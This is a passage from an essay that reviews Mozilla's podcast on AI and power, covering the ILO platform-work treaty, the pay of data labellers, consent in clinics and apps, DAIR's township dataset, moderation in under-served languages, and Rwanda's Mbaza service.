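The protections above do not cover a courier in Ecuador. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against the treaty and the United Kingdom abstained. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

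Workers under the convention can request a written explanation when an automated decision significantly harms them. If the decision is to withhold pay, suspend them or close their account, they can also request a review with "appropriate human involvement", as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* explains. This is weaker than the European rule, because the software may still make the decision and the worker must object afterwards. A courier in Quito might well get his review after the two days were over. It is also unclear how much human involvement is appropriate. The ILO was expected to adopt more detailed guidance alongside the convention but ran out of time.

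The law firm Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers* notes that these provisions were among the contested ones, partly because they arguably regulate technology, which is outside the ILO's mandate. This objection seems weak, because software that suspends a courier is doing what a manager used to do, and labour law applies to managers.

### The people who label the data

The convention also covers data work, the human labour of labelling, checking and moderating content that AI systems are trained on. The 2022 season had no episode on the subject. On the report's website, Mozilla gave the median pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as $2.83 an hour. The figure comes from *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, a 2021 study by Carlos Toxtli, Siddharth Suri and Saiph Savage, which counts unpaid time, such as time spent searching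 for tasks. Counting that time makes sense when asking what people can live on, but the result isn't comparable with advertised rates, which leave it out.

Mozilla followed with a full episode, *The Humans in the Machine*, in the 2023 season. Richard Mathenge led a team in Kenya that labelled sexual and violent text to help keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. He said Sama, the outsourcing company they worked for, gave them far too little psychological support. Junior workers earned less than $2 an hour, while Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times what it paid them. In May 2023, 150 content moderators met in Nairobi and voted to form a union.

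Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer who has represented close to 200 data workers. When a company's decision-makers are all abroad, the problem Meneses raised, she sues the company in the country where the harm happened. Some Kenyans fear this will drive away investment, but she replies that a company can both invest in Kenya and obey its laws.

Krista Pawloski, who works full-time on Mechanical Turk, described a problem much like the couriers'. A client can reject a large batch of work without giving a reason, and the worker's approval rating may then fall too low for her to get more work. Pawloski's group, Turkopticon, took one such worker to a meeting with Amazon. By Pawloski's account, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from the worker's record, so the worker still couldn't work.

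Better pay seems possible. Karya, an Indian data company, guarantees its workers about $5 an hour, which its co-founder Safiya Husain says is around 20 times the local minimum wage. She says Karya still makes a profit of 30 to 40%. It also pays workers again when it resells data they produced, although these payments had reached only a couple of hundred of its more than 30,000 workers.

### Consent in clinics and apps

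Patients are often in an even weaker position than workers. In Mozilla's *The AI Medicine Cabinet* (2022), the season's last episode, Radhika Radhakrishnan, a scholar from Bangalore, describes her fieldwork on diagnostic software in India. Small clinics scanned the eyes and bodies of rural patients and exchanged thousands of images with city hospitals, which often have partnerships with companies like Google, IBM and Microsoft. Developers tested their algorithms directly on these patients. Patients had to sign consent forms to get treatment, though some couldn't read them.

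Doctors assured Radhakrishnan that everything was fine because nobody complained. But a patient who refused the data collection would have lost the treatment, so the lack of complaints is poor evidence of consent. One practitioner told her that they didn't bother to explain the data collection, because rural patients wouldn't understand it.

The hospitals could argue that these areas have very few doctors, and that the software may find diseases that would otherwise go unnoticed. Radhakrishnan thinks the real solution is more doctors. Even if she is wrong, the shortage justifies only using software to treat people, not turning away those who won't supply test data, particularly since, by her account, some of the scans weren't needed for the diagnosis the patient had come for. She recommends separating treatment from the testing of algorithms, so that a patient could refuse the test and still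 see a doctor. Where the software is the only route to a diagnosis, the hospital would have to pay to provide another.

The medical staff also had no agreed answer to what would happen if the software got a diagnosis wrong. When Radhakrishnan asked technology workers about ethics and consent, they said these were the hospitals' responsibility. She adds that many regulations cover only the commercial use of a product, so companies can test on patients with little oversight. Her interviews don't establish how common these practices are in India, but a hospital can settle who is liable before it starts scanning people without knowing that.

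Jen Caltrider's team at Mozilla found a different problem with consent when it reviewed 32 mental health and prayer apps for *Privacy Not Included*, a shopping guide. Companies often promise never to share or sell data without the user's consent, but Caltrider found that some privacy policies define consent as downloading the app and registering. Someone looking for help with depression may therefore have unknowingly agreed to let the company use their data for advertising or sell it to data brokers.

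One app, the chatbot Wysa, impressed Caltrider's team. Its users need only a nickname, and the company says that within 24 hours it irreversibly removes any personal information they submit by accident. But reviewers can't easily check whether a company follows its own privacy policy. The team also often couldn't tell how the apps used AI, because the companies treat this as a trade secret. Caltrider wanted standards on bias and transparency for apps that use AI, but did not expect them soon. Without such standards, a company can change its policy the day after a good review, and users will find out only if somebody reads it again.

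## Datasets and tools built by the people they describe

Quito's couriers and India's rural patients were subject to systems that other people had built. The season's third remedy is for the people affected to build their own. Todd talks to people who do this with maps and social media posts in the third and fourth episodes, Mozilla's *AI from Above* (2022) and *The Truth Is out There* (2022). The last episode also covers a Covid phone service in Rwanda and an app for Black skin.

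### Raesetje Sefala's map of townships

Under apartheid, South Africa's government forced Black, Coloured and Indian people into townships on the outskirts of cities, with small, uniform plots and much less public money than the suburbs. The national statistics agency now groups townships and suburbs together as "formal residential areas". Raesetje Sefala, a computer vision researcher who grew up in the township of Lebowakgomo, wanted to know whether townships still received less public money than suburbs, but couldn't find official data on where they were. She works for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after Google fired her from its AI ethics team.

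Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, describe how they made their own data:

1. They gathered 550 satellite images from 2011 covering the whole country, a government map of land use, and the coordinates of 12,515,847 buildings, which the electricity company Eskom had compiled with a state research council.
2. Ten graduate students, at least one from each of the nine provinces, went through all 1,655 places in the "formal residential" category and marked the townships, often asking relatives. A place counted as a township if three students agreed, or if one student marked it and Wikipedia also listed it.
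3. The team drew a small circle around each building and gave it the label of the land it stood on. Land without buildings became a separate category.
4. They trained an image model to predict the label of every pixel, studied its mistakes, improved the data and trained it again.

The first model, trained on the land-use map alone, got 61% of pixels right, but 57% of the training pixels were farmland, so a model that always answered "farm" could score nearly as well. The first model scored 0.02 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adding the buildings raised the kappa to 0.63, and merging the original 12 categories into four raised it to 0.76.

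After the merger, the final labels put townships in a "non wealthy" category with villages, informal settlements and collective living quarters. Sefala had complained that the government hid townships in a larger category. Her final labels do this too, though they no longer hide poor areas among rich ones.

Todd says Sefala used AI to find that more than 2 million of the country's 12 million buildings are in townships. The paper confirms the total but has no figure for townships. Anyone with the data could get one without AI by counting Eskom's buildings inside the areas the students marked, so the students probably deserve more credit than the model.

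The model is more useful for years that nobody has labelled. The team ran it on 2017 images of Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, and estimated that about 60% of newly developed land had become wealthy housing and about 30% non-wealthy housing. But the model also classified only about 45% of the wealthy pixels from 2011 as still wealthy in 2017, which is hard to believe. The team had no 2017 labels to check against and warned that the images differed in resolution, so the trend is much less reliable than the 2011 map. Sefala also caught a mistake that a researcher in California might have missed. An early version misread some townships, including the one where she grew up, according to TimesLIVE's *African software developers using artificial intelligence to fight inequality* (2022).

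Some institutions have since used the data. MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024) reports that DAIR shared it in January 2024 with the Human Sciences Research Council, which advises the South African government on budgets for HIV treatment. The article also describes a smaller map by Ndifuna Ukwazi, a Cape Town housing group that spent five years identifying 2,700 parcels of vacant or underused public land in the city. Officials had often claimed that there was no land for affordable housing. A list of specific sites rebuts that claim better than DAIR's finding that over 70% of South Africa is vacant, since much of that land is presumably far from jobs.

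Sefala told the podcast that she chose not to work for a big technology company because "we don't solve the same problems". However, Google gave her a research award and computing credits for the project, and one of her co-authors worked at Google Research. Accepting a grant does not mean that Google directed the work, but the project was not fully independent of big tech.

### Who decides what a map shows

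Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in India, says Google Maps doesn't cover parts of Bangalore properly. Customers can't find the shops there, and a government that relies on such maps may not provide street lights or pavements. Being on the map also carries risks, and Sefala worries that a bank or insurer could use her data to charge people more because they live in a township. The same information helps health departments find people and lenders avoid them, and the episode's guests disagree about who should control it.

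Sefala's answer is to restrict access. Applicants have to say on a form what they want the data for, and DAIR allows only non-commercial use. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it depends on applicants telling the truth, and South African banks can already look up house prices on the property websites that Sefala's team used. DAIR has also published a map of the dataset on which anyone can report a wrong label. Residents can use it to object to errors, which Todd says people can rarely do, but an insurer can also use it to look up a neighbourhood without applying for access. In Mozilla's longer interview, Sefala says her team tries to be "gate keepers" and calls for more regulation of such data.

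Michael Running Wolf, a software engineer who founded Indigenous in AI, wants the community itself to decide what to publish, if anything. Indigenous communities have resisted publicising archaeological sites because the sites are very hard to protect once people know where they are. One of his friends built a digital map of important resources on tribal land for the tribe's own use. Running Wolf says nobody else would have bothered to make it.

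Kapoor proposes data stewards, intermediaries that decide for a community who may use data about it and on what terms. She points out that privacy law mostly protects personal data, and a map of a neighbourhood isn't about any one person. Yves Moreau saw a similar gap in research ethics, where a few volunteers' consent can expose a whole people to face recognition.

Denise McKenzie works for PLACE, a non-profit that photographs cities with drones and shares the images with governments. She wants local people to collect the data because experts who fly in miss things. In Côte d'Ivoire, PLACE's images are helping the government and communities prepare for floods. The images are also sharp enough to show air conditioners on roofs, which an AI system could count to estimate a district's electricity use.

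Running Wolf is surely right about a sacred site, where publication brings risk and hardly any benefit. But a township that needs a hospital needs somebody in government to know it exists. McKenzie's approach helps with that but offers little protection from the government itself, and such protection would matter a great deal to Shmyla Khan in Pakistan. Kapoor's stewards could in principle share a map with the health department and withhold it from the bank. But a steward needs money and a mandate, and a community may not agree on who should speak for it. On the podcast, Kapoor mentions non-profits that could organise residents to collect data, but doesn't explain how residents could remove a steward who served them badly.

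### Why platforms moderate some languages poorly

Social media companies rely on classifiers to find hate speech. These models learn from posts that human moderators have labelled, so a language with few moderators also tends to get poor software. Judging by the Facebook figures on Mozilla's website, most of the human effort has gone to the United States. Sahar Massachi, a former data engineer on Facebook's integrity team, suggests as a low bar that somebody at the company should understand any language spoken by a million people on its platform.

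Facebook has more users in India than in any other country, but it had no hate speech classifier for Hindi until 2018 or for Bengali until 2020, according to MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities*. It prioritised Amharic and Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, in the first half of 2021, after the country's civil war had begun. Knowing the language isn't always enough to moderate posts well. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites a Facebook manager who disclosed that most reviewers of Mandarin posts were in Singapore, although much of the content came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

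More data would solve only part of this. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The experts blamed companies for keeping user data to themselves and for investing little in markets that bring in little revenue. They also said that methods designed around English work poorly for languages that build long words from many parts, and for people who mix languages in one sentence. Models have improved since those interviews, so the technical complaint may be out of date, but the commercial one probably still holds.

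The episode features three groups that try to fill the gap:

- Code for Africa coordinates fact-checking teams in more than 170 newsrooms. It uses language software to search millions of articles for emerging stories, and its journalists' work becomes training data for further tools.
- Tattle, in India, began with WhatsApp, where false stories often spread as pictures or voice recordings with no link to trace. It collected messages from large public groups, wrote software to process images, audio and video in Indian languages, and built a searchable archive that matches messages with published fact checks. It found so much hate speech that it also had to build moderation tools for Hindi, Tamil and Indian English before it could release the data.
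- Hatebase, run by the Sentinel Project in Canada, is a list of hateful terms in 98 languages. Volunteers explain the terms and rate how offensive they are, and software then looks for them online. Human rights groups use it free, while large platforms can pay.

All three draw on knowledge the platforms lack, but each method has an obvious limit. Tattle can't access private WhatsApp chats because they are encrypted. A list like Hatebase can miss new code words and hatred expressed in ordinary vocabulary.

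### Two thousand fact checks and six million posts

Justin Arenstein, who founded Code for Africa, says its 30 fact-checkers produce perhaps 2,000 checks a year, and that Facebook alone labels or removes over 6 million posts based on them. At those rates, each fact-checker completes only a little more than one check a week, so the effect comes almost entirely from Facebook applying each verdict to many posts, about 3,000 on average.

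These round numbers come from Arenstein, and they are counts of posts rather than of people who changed their minds. Still, a team of 30 could not find and label 6 million posts itself. It relies on Facebook to do that, and Facebook can stop. Arenstein also says that platforms invite only the largest fact-checking networks to work with them, so equally good checks by smaller groups may have little effect.

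In August 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, boasted that its fact-checking network was the largest in the industry, with more than 90 partner organisations (Bickert, 2022, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*). In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and rate. The change applied only to the United States at first, so it didn't in itself end the work in Africa. But it showed fact-checkers everywhere that one executive could end their influence on the platform without finding fault with their checks. Community Notes would also be a poor substitute in a language with few speakers, because the system publishes a note only when enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

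Massachi's account of working at Facebook helps explain why this kind of work is easy to cut. Integrity teams, which try to limit harm on a platform, count as a cost, while growth teams bring in users. For example, he says that posts people have reshared many times are very likely to be bad. A "speed bump" that makes the next reshare slightly more trouble would be easy to add, but it is hard to get permission to launch something that reduces sharing. He says almost 90% of the job could be this sort of diplomacy. He is proud of his team's work on Brazil's 2018 election, which involved 14-hour shifts in a windowless room, but says that attention three weeks before a vote comes too late. By then, people may have spent a year building up football fan pages and slowly making them political.

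Massachi co-founded the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who do this work, so he has some interest in saying they need more power. The institute's own *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* gives him some support. In it, Allen found that 17.5% of Facebook's most widely viewed content broke the company's rules. For the same quarter, Bickert reported that bullying and harassment made up only eight or nine of every 10,000 views. Both figures can be right, because Bickert's covers one kind of violation across all views, while Allen's covers every kind among the most popular posts. Allen's is more relevant to Massachi's complaint about posts that spread widely.

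### Mbaza and the Kinyarwanda voices

Early in the pandemic, Rwanda's health agency was getting over 2,000 calls a day, more than it could handle. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan group that develops open-source software for African languages, helped it build Mbaza, which means "ask me" in Kinyarwanda. Remy Muhire of Digital Umuganda explained to Mozilla how the voice service works. A caller dials the hotline and asks, say, how many new cases there are. The software transcribes the question, picks out the keywords, looks up the current figure, and reads out the answer in a synthetic voice. Such a system needs only the keywords, not the meaning of the whole sentence. It can't make up a statistic as a modern chatbot might, although a wrongly transcribed keyword could bring up the answer to a different question.

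Digital Umuganda's *Challenges & opportunities in building & accessing AI services in Rwanda* reports that Mbaza gave more than 14 million answers to 2.2 million people, or about six each. But most of those answers may have had little to do with speech recognition. In December 2021, when Mbaza had 580,000 users, the European Commission said the service used simple text messages and would add voice in the next version. Muhire also mentions WhatsApp, Telegram and dialled short codes. The total is good evidence that Rwandans wanted health information in their own language on basic phones, but much weaker evidence that the voice technology worked well.

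The voices came from Common Voice, Mozilla's project in which volunteers record sentences and check one another's recordings. Digital Umuganda, which grew out of a Mozilla hackathon in 2018, gathered over 2,200 hours of Kinyarwanda from more than 1,000 speakers. Mozilla was therefore praising a project it had helped create. The recordings have remained useful since the pandemic. In 2025 *Hello Afrika*, which makes voice commands for African languages, started with Kinyarwanda because Rwandans had already collected speech data.

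The European Union and Germany's development agency supported Mbaza through a project that ended on 1 August 2022, six weeks before the episode came out. In January 2026 Rwanda's Ministry of Local Government launched a different service under the same name, through which people can send complaints to public offices. Offices must respond within five working days, and the ministry follows up on late cases, according to Umunota's *Rwanda launches ‘Mbaza’ platform to give citizens faster access to government services* (2026). The service's AI agent comes from Proto, a Canadian company. Proto (2025) announced that it would supply voice and text in Kinyarwanda using its own language engine, with funding from the Gates Foundation.

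### Melalogic's exchange

Avery Smith, a software engineer in Maryland, lost his wife Latoya to melanoma, a skin cancer, in 2011. She was a doctor, but many people believed that Black people didn't get the disease. It is more common in white people, but Black patients are more likely to die of it, according to Technical.ly. Smith later found that a collection of tens of thousands of skin photographs for machine learning had virtually none of Black skin. The people who ran it admitted this and invited him to contribute.

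Smith instead started a company called Melalogic. Users upload photographs of a skin problem and get feedback from doctors. In exchange, he asks them to donate the pictures, which the company anonymises, labels and adds to a dataset for training diagnostic software. He hopes the software will eventually diagnose thousands of conditions. Mozilla, which gave him an award for the project, again had a stake in its success.

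The exchange resembles the one at the Indian clinics more than the episode suggests, since people in both cases give images and get medical advice. Melalogic at least tells its users why it wants the pictures, and the software is meant to help people like them. It would be fairer still if users could get the same advice without donating. The labels may also be a problem. A doctor can't always be certain about a mole from a phone picture without a biopsy, and a model trained on the doctor's guesses would learn the wrong ones too.

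Smith was right about the flaw. The Melanoma Research Alliance's *Improving AI Performance for People of Color* describes how Roxana Daneshjou, James Zou and their colleagues showed that skin-disease algorithms did worse on brown and black skin, and that further training on more diverse images could help close the gap. Their result predates today's general models, so it is a poor guide to how well those models perform on dark skin. It also suggests that the software's performance depends more on the photographs than on Smith's personal story, which he considers an advantage over Google. A large company with good photographs could make the same improvement.

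### Coverage by large companies

Big companies now offer some of what these projects set out to provide. The telecoms company MTN, for example, has presented a prototype assistant that understands Kinyarwanda and is meant for people without smartphones, according to The New Times' *MTN Unveils 'Ms. Baza' Ai Assistant to Bridge Rwanda's Digital Divide*. Researchers also depend less on donated voices. The Kinyarwanda in *WorldSpeech* (2026), a collection of recordings for training speech models, comes from Rwanda's parliament and Voice of America broadcasts.

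Quality seems to be further behind. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), the columnist Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could make a language model sound natural to ordinary Rwandans. He found two people, but both were busy for the rest of the year. ICTworks' *Voice Isn’t Failing LMICs* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of voice services in poorer countries to a lack of good language data. More money is arriving. Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026) reports on a programme for languages that over 500 million people speak.

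If large models do become excellent in Kinyarwanda, a woman who wants her test result probably won't care who built the service, and she should use whichever works best. The season's guests would reply that being served by a company doesn't give her a say in what it does. The company can change the price, keep the recordings or drop the language, and its users can only complain. Meta's treatment of its American fact-checkers is a concrete example of this worry.

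Community projects have the same problem with their funders, though. European governments, Mozilla, Google and the Gates Foundation have all paid for parts of this work, and any of them can stop. The Kinyarwanda recordings are protected because they are open, so the next developer can use them even if others have lost interest. Openness also lets Google and Proto use them, and the volunteers have no veto. That is probably a good trade for a national language with 12 million speakers, because neglect is the greater danger, but Running Wolf's communities may reasonably refuse it.

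Smith can't make his users' medical photographs public, because they are too private. If he closed or sold Melalogic, his users would have to rely on whatever the company had promised them about their pictures. An independent steward would be more useful to them than to almost anyone else in the season.
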